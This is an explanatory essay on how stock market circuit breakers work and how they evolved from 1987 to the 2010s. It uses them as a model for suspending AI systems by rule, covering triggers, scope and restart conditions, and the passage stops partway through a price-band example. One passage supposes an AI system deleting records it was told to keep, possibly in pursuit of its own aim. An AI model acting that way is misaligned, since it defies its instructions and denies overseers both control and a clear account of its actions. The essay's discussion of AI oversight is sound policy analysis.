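# Stock market circuit breakers as a model for suspending AI systems by rule

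## How a rule-based halt works

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that stops trading automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They gave them their present form in 2012, after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and rebounded in a single afternoon. The best-known kind, the market-wide circuit breaker, stops all US stock trading when a broad index falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close.

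A government or an AI company could write a rule of the same form for an AI system: if some warning sign reaches a stated level, the system stops. Markets have lived with such rules for almost forty years, with published thresholds and a public record of the halts, so they are a good place to see what the rules do in practice. (In machine learning, "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated technique, which trains a language model so that its internal processing breaks off when it starts on harmful text.)

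An exchange matches orders to buy with orders to sell. A market has liquidity when enough people are ready to trade near the current price that a large sale barely moves it. An order imbalance occurs when far more shares are offered than anyone will buy at the current price, and the price then has to fall until it attracts enough buyers. An index such as the S&P 500 combines the share prices of about 500 large US companies into one number. Index futures are contracts on the value of that number at a later date. They trade through most of the night, so by morning their prices show roughly where stocks will open.

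### The parts of the rule

Any automatic halt needs a measured quantity, a reference value to compare it with, and a threshold. It also needs a scope, a duration, a reopening rule, and a provision for who, if anyone, may override it. The measured quantity and the threshold together make up the trigger.

The US rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous trading day. The exchanges and their industry advisers described the mechanics in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote after four halts in March 2020. Early each morning, a data processor that the exchanges share computes three thresholds, at 7%, 13% and 20% below the last close. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, the processor receives a new index value every second and checks it against those thresholds. If the index reaches one, the processor sends out a message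 and the exchanges stop trading.

A worked example makes the thresholds concrete. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026) gives a close of 7,401.26 for December 2. The lines for the next day follow by multiplication (7,401.26 × 0.93, and so on):

| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value on December 3 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
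| 1 | 7% | 6,883.17 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 6,439.10 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 5,921.01 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index falls to 6,883 at 11:00 that morning, trading stops until at least 11:15. If the index then rises to 6,950 and falls to 6,850 in the afternoon, trading continues, because Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day. The next halt would come at 6,439.10. If the index first reached 6,439.10 at 3:30 p.m., trading would continue until the 4:00 close unless the index fell to 5,921.01.

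A halt covers every listed stock on every US exchange, more than 9,000 of them in March 2020, along with the options on those stocks. It also covers trades that brokers arrange away from the exchanges. *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a rule of the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, requires members to stop trading the moment the halt becomes public. Index futures trade on a different exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and in March 2020 futures trading did not stop automatically. CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped the futures by hand, about a minute late. The Working Group counted some 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes.

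Rises don't trigger the rule, and it measures falls only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. Other devices cover smaller targets. A price band (officially, limit up/limit down) is a moving range around a single stock's recent price. For most large companies, FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* puts it at 5% either side of the average price over the preceding five minutes. Trades outside the band are not allowed, and if a stock stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in it generally stops for five minutes. A kill switch is narrower still, stopping one program or one firm while the rest of the market keeps running.

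The fifteen minutes are a minimum. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, noted in the order that made the present rule permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), that the rule sets no time by which trading must resume. Trading in each stock then depends on an auction, which gathers the waiting orders to find one price at which to trade them. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) describes the process for its own market and its sister exchanges in its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). On the NYSE, a specialist firm assigned to the stock can take over and set the price by hand if conditions are bad enough. On the sister exchanges, software tries to find a price within a permitted range; if it fails, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later. There are no reopening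 auctions after 3:50 p.m., so a stock that is still halted waits for the closing auction.

When the halt's fixed time runs out, an auction sets a price and trading resumes, possibly at a much lower level. The rule does not require anyone to check whether the trouble has passed. The index need not have recovered, and the cause of its fall may still be unknown.

The rule's wording leaves little room to override a halt. The NYSE rule, which the securities-industry blog BrokeAndBroker reproduces under its old number, 80B, says that after a qualifying fall the exchange "shall halt" trading in all stocks and "shall not reopen" for the stated time. Software enforces part of this. On the exchanges of another operator, Cboe, an early message to resume trading does not take effect until the fifteen minutes have passed, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020). People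 can lengthen a halt or order one that no rule requires, but an exchange official who thinks a 7% fall is harmless must still halt trading.

### What a halt is for

Exchanges and regulators give three reasons for stopping a falling market, and keeping prices up is not among them.

The most cited reason for halting trading is to give investors time to absorb information. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the NYSE, said in IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide from a financial-law magazine, that a pause lets investors understand what is happening and decide what to do. In its order, the SEC similarly refers to a chance to assess market conditions. This reason makes most sense when prices have fallen faster than the news could spread, and less when everyone has known the bad news since the evening before.

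A pause also gives buyers time to arrive. In a fast fall, the sellers are already in the market, but many people who would buy at the new price have not yet noticed it or raised the cash. Some reopening rules are based on this idea. The exchange that lists a paused stock can extend the pause by five minutes if buy and sell orders are still badly out of balance. NBC Miami explained that overnight trading in S&P futures stops after a 7% fall and resumes only when somebody is willing to buy at that price, however long that takes.

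The remaining reason is that without an orderly halt, the market may stop in a disorderly way. The Working Group described the rule as a brake for falls so steep that they "may exhaust market liquidity". James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told IFLR that the computers that match orders do not check whether a price makes sense, so if someone offers a share for a penny and no better bid is left, the share may sell for a penny. A halt at a known threshold, with known steps for reopening, prevents such trades.

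A halt does not guarantee a better price afterwards. If the bad news is true, the market keeps falling after it reopens, but the halt has still worked if sellers can now find real buyers.

### False halts and missed halts

A rule with a fixed threshold can trigger a halt when none was needed (a false halt) or fail to trigger one when it was needed (a missed halt). Lowering the threshold reduces missed halts but increases false ones, and raising it does the reverse.

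US regulators have tried both low and high thresholds for halting the market. In October 1997, a 4.5% fall stopped trading. The SEC then approved a first threshold of 10%, which the 9% plunge of May 2010 did not reach. The first threshold is now 7%. The Working Group considered 5% but rejected it, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

Recent prices show the effect of that choice. According to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026), the index fell 4.36% on November 5, 2026, from 7,688.62 to 7,353.73, its worst day since a loss of nearly 6% on April 4, 2025. The 7% threshold that November day was 7,150.42, so the index closed about 200 points above it. The April 2025 fall would have crossed a 5% threshold, and both falls would have crossed a 4% threshold. These figures don't show whether a halt on either day would have helped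 anyone.

That difficulty remains even when the measurement is perfect. Everyone agrees that the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020, but not on whether the market needed to stop. Angel called most of those halts "totally unnecessary" because on several of the mornings the market had just opened with an auction, at prices traders had expected overnight, and minutes later the rule stopped it to hold another auction. His complaint is about the reference value. IFLR suggested in the same guide that falls be measured from the morning's opening auction instead of the previous close, so that overnight news would no longer count towards the trigger. The Working Group looked at the same early halts and recommended no change.

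False halts also do harm. Some investors need to sell for cash to live on or to run a business, and institutions that adjust their hedges all day carry more risk while they cannot trade. Critics also suspect a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell first, pushing the price towards the trigger. But a false halt of fifteen minutes does little harm, which is part of why exchanges can tolerate a crude trigger.

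### Halts that people decide on

A discretionary halt is one that somebody decides on at the time, without a rule requiring it. According to a client memo from the law firm Shearman (2020), the SEC may suspend all US stock trading for up to 90 days if it believes the public interest requires it. It must first notify the President, who can block the suspension. Exchanges may also close on their own authority, though they normally coordinate with the SEC. They have rarely done so in a crisis, but they closed for four days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and for two days after Hurricane Sandy.

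An index rule would not have helped in either case, because a trigger tied to share prices does not measure an attack on the city or a storm. People with discretion can respond to events that a rule's writers never thought to measure. But they must decide under pressure and may have reasons to wait. This is the usual argument for precommitment, which means binding oneself now to an action one may later be tempted to avoid.

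A halt can combine fixed rules with human judgment. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reported that several exchanges planned to begin trading through the night on December 6, 2026, in hours when the market-wide rule does not apply. For that session, the exchanges proposed a fixed price band in the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). The band would automatically prevent trades in most stocks at more than 20% above or below the day's last prices. If orders kept landing outside the band, a person at the exchange that lists the stock may decide to halt it, and the rule would then keep it halted for the rest of the overnight session.

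### The question for AI

A similar rule for AI would need a counterpart to each part of the market rule. For scope, the rule would have to specify which activities stop. A company could stop training, the process that produces or changes a system. It could stop using a system internally, where staff may rely on it for research and programming. Or it could withdraw the service it offers to the public. A suspension is a temporary stop to any of these activities. Stopping one does not stop the others, so a system that customers can no longer reach may still be running inside the company that built it.

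The quantity that triggers a halt is harder to measure in an AI system than in a market. Many proposals stem from the worry that a system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and no feed measures that every second. If a system deletes records it was told to keep, it may have misread the instruction, taken a careless shortcut, or acted on an aim of its own. The deleted records look the same in all three cases, and engineers who study the incident for a week may still disagree about the cause. Besides arguing about whether a halt was needed, as they do with markets, people may argue about whether the threshold was crossed at all.

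When trading is halted by mistake, an investor who cannot sell for fifteen minutes is rarely worse off by the evening. A company or clinic that relies on an AI system for its daily work can't wait out a mistaken halt of several weeks so easily, and the harm grows with the number of people who depend on the system. Failing to halt a system that should be stopped could do far more harm, depending on what the system can do.

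The reopening rule may be the hardest part of a circuit breaker to apply to AI systems. A market can restart on a timer because buyers arrive during the pause. An AI system is the same when it is switched back on, whether it was off for fifteen minutes or a month. Before it restarts, someone has to find and repair the fault or show that there was none, and a rule written in advance would have to state what counts as having done so.

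## The 1987 crash and the first circuit breakers

US stock markets had no circuit breakers in October 1987. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average (the Dow), an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. That day and the next, each exchange had to decide for itself what trading to stop and when. President Reagan then gave a commission led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, 60 days to find out what had happened. The US circuit breaker rule grew out of the commission's findings, which were published in January 1988 and became known as the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

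### Two days without a rule

Prices had begun to fall the week before, after poor US trade figures and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. The Task Force blamed much of what followed on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors follow a formula to sell more the further prices fall. These investors sold mainly index futures in Chicago, where they expected to find more buyers. Traders called index arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching stocks in New York, so the selling pressure reached both markets. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion within days. Total trading on the NYSE that Monday, a record, was just under $21 billion.

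By Monday afternoon the NYSE's equipment was failing. Its system for computerized orders, called DOT, received orders for 396 million shares that day, more than the printers on the trading floor could handle. After about 2:00 p.m., some arbitrageurs stopped sending orders that might go through too late. Futures then dropped far below the value of the stocks, which scared off potential stock buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

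On Nasdaq, where dealers traded by telephone and computer, a safeguard designed to protect dealers from bad trades stopped much of the automatic trading. It blocked automatic trades in a stock whenever the quotes made no sense because one dealer was offering to sell at or below the price another would pay. The automatic systems could not trade the top 50 Nasdaq stocks for an average of 43% of Monday and about 53% of Tuesday.

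The Federal Reserve announced at 8:15 on Tuesday morning that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system, and the Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour. The rally ended at about 10:00. Over the next two and a quarter hours, futures fell 27%, to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400. The index had closed at 1,738 on Monday.

The exchanges responded to this in different ways:

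- The NYSE stayed open. From the start of the day, however, it barred securities firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account, and in the course of the day it halted 175 individual stocks, some of them among its most active.
- The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11:45. It had a rule that at least 80% of the stocks in its index had to be open for trading in New York.
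- The CME suspended index futures at 12:15. According to the Task Force, it was reacting to the halts in individual stocks and to a rumor that the NYSE was about to close.

The options exchange's rule was the closest thing to a circuit breaker used that day, but it depended on the state of another market rather than on how far prices had fallen. The CME had no set threshold for halting trading. It halted partly because it expected the NYSE to do the same, but the NYSE stayed open.

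With futures shut, the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. Stopping futures trading may well have caused this rally. The Task Force explained that the halt had cut off most of the portfolio insurers and had removed the frightening futures price from traders' screens. But when futures reopened at 1:05 p.m., the insurers went back to selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Prices began a lasting recovery at around 2:00, when a series of large companies announced that they would buy back their shares. The Dow ended the day 102 points up.

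The Task Force thought the worst danger at midday on Tuesday was a collapse of credit. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of every trade and collects money from the losers to pay the winners. Rumors spread that the CME's clearinghouse was failing. The rumors were false, but the clearinghouse didn't pay two investment banks the roughly $1.5 billion it owed them until after 3:00 p.m. The Task Force wrote that if prices had kept falling, some dealers might have run short of capital, and the major exchanges might then have decided to halt trading, with possibly severe consequences.

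### The case for planning halts

The Task Force, which feared an unplanned closure, recommended planned halts. It noted that trading had stopped anyway as order systems jammed, telephones went unanswered and exchanges closed one after another. It argued that a market can absorb only so much one-sided selling before trading breaks down, so exchanges can only choose between halts they have designed together and what the Task Force called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

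A planned halt would give firms time to settle their debts and find out who was still solvent. It would also give exchanges time to publish order imbalances and so attract buyers. The Task Force also expected a benefit before any crash. Portfolio insurers had assumed that they could sell huge amounts quickly without moving the price much. If everyone knows that trading will stop after a large fall, a strategy that depends on selling all the way down plainly won't work, and fewer investors will rely on it, even if the rule is never triggered.

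The Task Force insisted that trading in stocks, options and futures stop together, because uncoordinated halts on Tuesday had caused problems. It did not recommend a threshold for triggering a halt or say how long one should last.

The Brady Report conceded that halts interfere with hedging and can trap investors who want to get out, but replied that a violent market traps them anyway. That reply holds when the market has seized up, but when prices are falling fast and trades are still going through, the halt itself traps investors. The case for a planned halt therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set, which people disagreed about from the start.

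The Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported that traders generally thought the proposals too radical. John Phelan, the head of the NYSE, accepted much of the panel's analysis but did not endorse its call for additional circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*.

In May 1988 the Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the main federal financial regulators, proposed a first trading halt when the Dow had fallen 250 points. Robert Kirby, a fund manager who had served on the Brady commission, thought that was much too late. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. He suggested a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, so that traders would come to treat halts as routine.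 George Gould (1988), a senior Treasury official, argued against narrow limits in testimony that June. He said that markets have to be free to move to new prices, and that narrow limits that often shut them would defeat their own purpose.

The Dow was a little above 2,000, so Kirby's 100 points was a fall of about 5%, and 250 points was about 12%. Kirby wanted traders to have practice with halts before a real emergency, while Gould thought each halt did damage of its own. Nobody had any record of market-wide halts that could settle the disagreement, and the regulators chose to make halts rare.

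### The 1988 rule and the rising index

The exchanges adopted the proposal in October 1988. If the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, trading in stocks, stock options and index futures would stop for one hour. If it fell 400 points, trading would stop for two hours. At the time, these thresholds were falls of about 12% and 19%. A staff report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) traces the rule's later history.

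The exchanges had fixed the thresholds in points, however, and the percentage that a point represents depends on the level of the index:

percentage fall needed = points in the rule ÷ previous close × 100

After the Dow doubles, a fall half as large in percentage terms triggers a 250-point rule. The regulators who proposed the rule foresaw this and expected to review the thresholds every quarter to keep them near 12% and 20%. But the exchanges left the thresholds unchanged for more than eight years, while the Dow roughly tripled.

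| Date | Approximate previous close | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 2,100 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| July 1996 | 5,600 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) |
| Late 1996 | 6,100 | 250 points (4.1%) | 400 points (6.6%) |
| October 27, 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) |

(The percentage for the first threshold in late 1996 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The first three index levels follow from the percentages.)

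In October 1989 the Dow fell 6.91% in a day without reaching the 250-point threshold for halting trading. By 1996, a fall of little more than 4% would have reached the same threshold. A sell-off on March 8 of that year came close, and the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Rethinks Stock Market ‘Circuit Breakers’* (1996) reported that a growing number of traders, investors and academics thought the restrictions were out of date.

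The SEC and the futures regulator had begun pressing for changes by then. In July 1996 the exchanges halved the length of the halts, to 30 minutes and one hour. They also dropped a procedure that had let them reopen briefly, or at least set closing prices, after some halts late in the day. They did not change the thresholds, although both agencies urged them to. That October the agencies again urged the exchanges to agree on new ones. A coordinated halt requires the same thresholds on every exchange, so no exchange could sensibly change them on its own.

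In January 1997 the thresholds rose to 350 and 550 points. The SEC approved the change but said the new thresholds were still too low. Even at the Dow's lowest level that year, about 6,400, a 350-point fall was only 5.5%.

A lesser NYSE rule, the "collar," drifted further from its original purpose of restricting index arbitrage on unusual days. It applied whenever the Dow moved 50 points up or down, which was about 2.5% when the exchange proposed the rule in 1988. The first draft let the exchange adjust the number to keep it at 2.5%, but the exchange never did. The collar took effect nine times in 1993. After the index had risen further, the collar was taking effect more than once per trading session on average, according to the President's Working Group.

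### The halts of October 27, 1997

The market-wide rule first stopped trading on Monday, October 27, 1997, as investors worried that financial turmoil in Asia would hurt US company profits. CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) reported that the Dow was down 354.37 points, at 7,361.04, when the halt began, so Friday's close was 7,715.41. The first threshold, a fall of 350 points, was therefore 7,365.41, or 4.54% below Friday's close, and the second was 7,165.41.

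At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold, then recovered by about 70 points. It crossed the threshold at 2:36, and trading stopped for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen far enough to trigger the second halt. That halt was to last an hour, but only 30 minutes remained in the trading day, so the market stayed closed until Tuesday. The Dow closed at 7,161.15, down 7.18%.

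If the exchanges had kept the first threshold at 12%, trading would have stopped only after a fall of 926 points, but the actual fall that day was 554 points.

The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that the first threshold was too low and the early close unnecessary. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The President's Working Group, whose staff used the same research, found that liquidity had not run out, brokers had no serious cash problems and few orders were delayed. Most traders waited during the first halt. Half the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE were trading again within two minutes of the reopening and 90% within seven, faster than on an ordinary morning the week before.

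These findings matter for the Brady report's main argument, that a planned halt is better than a chaotic one, because in 1997 there was no chaotic halt for the planned one to replace. The agencies were judging a rule they had approved, but they had been asking for higher thresholds since 1996, so their judgment was hardly hindsight. Both staffs acknowledged that their evidence covers only a moderate fall, and it is of little use for predicting how a halt would work in a crash like that of 1987.

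### Selling between the two halts

The 24 minutes between the halts worried the staff more. Prices fell faster than at any earlier stage of the day, and trading became more expensive. The table below uses the President's Working Group's figures. The effective spread measures the cost of trading and is twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

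| Time of day | Rate of fall in S&P 500 stocks, October 27 | Effective spread per share, October 27 | Effective spread per share, October 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% a minute | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 p.m. to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% a minute | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 p.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% a minute | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

One explanation is a magnet effect, in which traders rushed to sell before the second halt could lock them in overnight. The SEC staff thought fear of an early close might have sped up the selling. Some of the selling may have moved to futures, where orders went through faster in the little time left, and stock prices then followed futures down.

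Other evidence fits this less well. Prices fell fastest in bursts around 3:12, 3:14 and 3:24, and the fall slowed just before 3:30, when a rush to sell should have been strongest. Several firms that traded by quantitative models told the SEC staff that the approaching thresholds had not made them sell more. The market was also volatile for other reasons, and the President's Working Group would not treat the effect as proven from a single afternoon.

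Its staff found no clear magnet effect before the first halt. Prices had bounced when the Dow came within seven points of the threshold, and trading volume did not rise markedly just before 2:36. If the second threshold did draw sellers in, the most likely reason is that anyone caught by the second halt had to hold their shares overnight, whereas the first halt lasted only half an hour.

An early close harms more than the investors trying to sell that day. Funds need closing prices to value their holdings, and firms that trade options and other derivatives often need to trade at the close to hedge their risks. The staff warned that some firms could have suffered severe losses if October 27 had been an expiry date for most exchange-traded derivatives.

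On Tuesday the Dow fell another 188 points by 10:06 a.m., then rallied to close 337 points up. The SEC staff attributed the recovery to buyers who now found prices attractive. No one knows whether the forced overnight break in trading helped them.

### The thresholds of April 1998

The heads of the four agencies in the President's Working Group had by now become wary of halts in general. Their representatives told a Senate subcommittee in January 1998 that markets work best without artificial constraints such as circuit breakers, and should stay open for as long as they function. As a stopgap, the exchanges agreed not to impose the 350-point halt from 3:00 p.m. onwards. The full revision took effect on April 15:

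| Fall in the Dow | Time of day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| 10% | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30-minute halt |
| 10% | From 2:30 p.m. | No halt |
| 20% | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two-hour halt |
| 20% | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | One-hour halt |
| 20% | From 2:00 p.m. | Closed for the day |
| 30% | Any time | Closed for the day |

Under these rules, the fall of October 27 would not have stopped trading. The time-of-day provisions addressed the other complaint, since a 10% fall late in the afternoon could no longer keep traders from trading at the close. The staff accepted a full closure after a 30% fall because a market that had fallen that far might be unable to continue anyway.

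The exchanges still expressed the thresholds in points, but at the start of each quarter the NYSE would recalculate them from the Dow's average close over the previous month. If that average was 8,000, the 10% threshold for the quarter was 800 points. If the Dow then climbed to 8,800, those 800 points were a fall of only 9.1%, but the next recalculation would correct the error. (Since the revision of 2012, the recalculation has been daily.)

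The limits on stocks and futures were still not fully coordinated. The CME would not let S&P 500 futures fall more than 20% in a day, while stocks could in principle keep trading until they were down 30%. The regulators noted the mismatch and approved the rules anyway.

Recalculation also adjusts the thresholds only for the level of the index. The danger in a given fall had changed too, because exchanges had bought faster systems since 1987 and investors now settled their trades sooner. By 1998 the NYSE could handle five times the trading volume of October 1987, so a fall that would have overwhelmed it then might now pass without trouble. The staff asked regulators and exchanges to keep reviewing the thresholds as the markets changed.

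The new rule would rarely halt trading. The fall of October 27 was the Dow's tenth largest in percentage terms since 1915, so the index could have lost 10% in a day at most nine times in more than eighty years.

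## The 2010 flash crash and price bands for single stocks

The first serious test of the 1998 thresholds came on Thursday, May 6, 2010. Within minutes that afternoon, the Dow fell to 9.2% below its previous close and then rebounded, and some shares traded for a cent. Trading did not stop, because the first threshold was a 10% drop.

The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash, and their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) followed at the end of September.

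### How the buyers disappeared

Stocks had been sliding since the morning on fears that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, the most popular futures on the S&P 500, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Reuters, in a report carried by NBC5, named the company as Waddell & Reed.

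The company used a program to do the selling. According to the CFTC and SEC, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts if 20,000 had traded in the last minute, and 5,400 if 60,000 had. Such a formula does little harm as long as high volume means that many people want to buy.

The early buyers that afternoon included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and try to end up owning almost nothing. They soon wanted to get rid of what they had bought, and they sold much of it to one another. The final report found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume rose sharply, which raised the program's target, even as standing orders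 to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-mini bottomed at 1,056, down 9.3% from its last settlement price.

Stocks followed the futures down. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved too sharply to trust. Each pause made sense for the firm that designed it, but so many firms paused at once that the market lost its buyers. In some stocks, the only bids left were stub quotes, prices such as one cent that dealers posted to satisfy a rule and never expected to pay.

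About 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price during the crash. But Procter & Gamble, one of the country's largest companies, fell 36%, to $39.37. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities and trade like shares, made up about 70% of the securities that fell 60% or more.

The NYSE had its own brake for single stocks, called a liquidity replenishment point. For example, if a $20 share moved 40 cents too quickly, automatic trading on the NYSE stopped for anywhere from a fraction of a second to more than a minute while a specialist looked for buyers. Other exchanges had no such brake, so orders could go to them while the NYSE slowed down, much as in 1987. Some people told the CFTC and SEC that the brake drove sellers to places with even fewer buyers, while others said it gathered buyers who then absorbed some of the selling.

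People still disagree about what caused the crash. The final report put the fund company's program near the start of the chain of events. But the company accounted for only about 9% of E-mini volume while it was selling, and it and others had made hedging sales of similar size before. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", though he too thought the big sale had sent an already nervous market into shock. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to move prices in his favor. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash remains in dispute. Exchanges could design a better brake without resolving these disputes, because a rule based on prices can be applied without knowing why they fell.

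### Why this was a missed halt

At its lowest, the Dow was about 90 points short of a 10% fall from the previous close. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the plunge began after 2:30 p.m. In response to the false halt of October 1997, the exchanges had changed their rules so that only a fall of 20% or more would halt trading in the last 90 minutes of the day.

The evidence that the market needed one is in the trades themselves. The preliminary report sorted those made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. by how far their price was from the stock's price at 2:40. Grouped more coarsely, the trades at lower prices look like this:

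| Price compared with 2:40 p.m. | Number of trades | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% lower | 4,912,125 | $37.4 billion |
| 10% to 60% lower | 87,126 | $656 million |
| 60% to 100% lower | 14,473 | $8.3 million |

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Their usual rules let them review trades that were only 3% to 10% off, depending on the share price. They could set a higher threshold for an event that hit many markets at once, and they normally discussed such decisions on a conference call.

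So an investor whose shares had sold for 65% too little got them back, while one whose shares had sold for 55% too little took the loss. The middle row of the table has six times as many trades as the bottom one, and about 80 times as much money. Not all of those trades were mistakes, but many came from small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a price fell to a certain level. The exchanges had to decide afterward which trades to cancel, and a halt would have spared them many of those decisions.

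A market-wide halt would still have been a blunt response, because it would have stopped trading in thousands of stocks that had fallen 5% or 6% and still had buyers, to protect a minority that had none. The broad market also began to recover within minutes without one. Markets most obviously lacked a way to halt or limit trading in an individual stock on every exchange at once.

### The five-second pause

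One safeguard, on the futures exchange, did work that afternoon. CME's software monitors stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell at a given price. Executing one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the software calculates that such a chain would move the E-mini more than six points, or about 0.6%, it pauses trading before the chain can start. The pause lasts five seconds during the day. CME originally built the feature for thin trading at night.

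The pause began at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price rose to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had let buyers come in, "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium". CME Group also pointed out that futures stopped falling at the pause, while stocks, which had no such pause, fell further.

The times in the preliminary report support the second claim. The pause in futures trading did not protect the stock market, where 27 of the 30 stocks in the Dow hit their lows after futures had reopened. Procter & Gamble hit its low 102 seconds after the reopening.

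CME's first claim is harder to check. In its favor, the big seller kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, while the price was rising. Buying must therefore have changed, and in the 23 minutes after the pause, investors who meant to hold their contracts bought a net total of more than 110,000. But this type of pause only happens when prices are falling very fast, and such falls often end in a bounce anyway. By then the E-mini was cheap enough to attract bargain hunters even without a pause. CME also has an interest in the answer. The same feature had paused E-mini trading several times in the autumn of 2008, and comparing those occasions with equally steep falls that caused no pause would provide better evidence than May 6 alone.

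Of the reasons that exchanges give for halts, only the arrival of buyers could explain how a five-second pause helped, if it did. Nobody can take in the news and reconsider an investment in that time, but computers can detect that the price is no longer dropping and place new orders.

### The market-wide rule of 2012

Regulators made two changes. The first was to the market-wide rule, whose current version the SEC approved in May 2012 to suit fast electronic trading. That version lowered the thresholds from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%, and cut halts at the lower two levels to 15 minutes.

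The shorter halts also let the exchanges move the start of the late-day exemption from 2:30 p.m. to 3:25. A one-hour halt at 3:20 would have closed the market for the day, but a 15-minute halt leaves 25 minutes for reopening and trading before the close.

The S&P 500 also replaced the Dow as the index used to trigger market-wide halts. One advantage is that a single stock's bad prices affect the S&P 500 much less, because it covers 500 companies and weights them by size. The Dow adds up the prices of 30 shares and divides by a fixed number, and in 2010 each dollar that any of them lost took about 7.5 points off the index. Procter & Gamble's brief drop of some $22 on May 6 would therefore have taken over 160 points, about 1.5%, off the Dow, at prices that reflected little more than a lack of bids.

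The new rule would have stopped trading on May 6. The S&P 500 had closed at about 1,166 the day before, so the 7% threshold would have been about 1,084. The index bottomed at 1,065.79, between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. A 15-minute halt would have started shortly before that and kept the market shut until about 3:00. Since the trades against stub quotes mostly came after 2:45, the halt would have prevented many of them. It would also have interrupted a recovery that was already starting in the futures market. Nobody can say whether an auction at 3:00 would have produced better prices than the market reached by itself. The rule first halted trading in March 2020.

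### How a price band works

The second repair was for single stocks. From June 2010, the exchanges paused trading in a large company's stock on all markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. The rule's flaw was that it could react only after a trade at a bad price had taken place, and a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. This happened to the first stock the rule paused, the Washington Post Company, on June 16.

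Price bands, which replaced this rule in stages from April 2013, block trades outside a set price range rather than reacting after they happen. They pause the stock only if the price stays at the edge of that range.

The exchanges' shared data processor updates the reference price, a stock's average price over the last five minutes, only if the new figure differs from the old one by at least 1%, and then keeps it for at least 30 seconds. The band extends 5% either side of the reference price for most large companies, 10% for most smaller ones, and further for shares that cost $3 or less. Some bands double in width near the close of trading.

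Suppose that a large company's shares have been trading at $50 when somebody starts to sell in a hurry:

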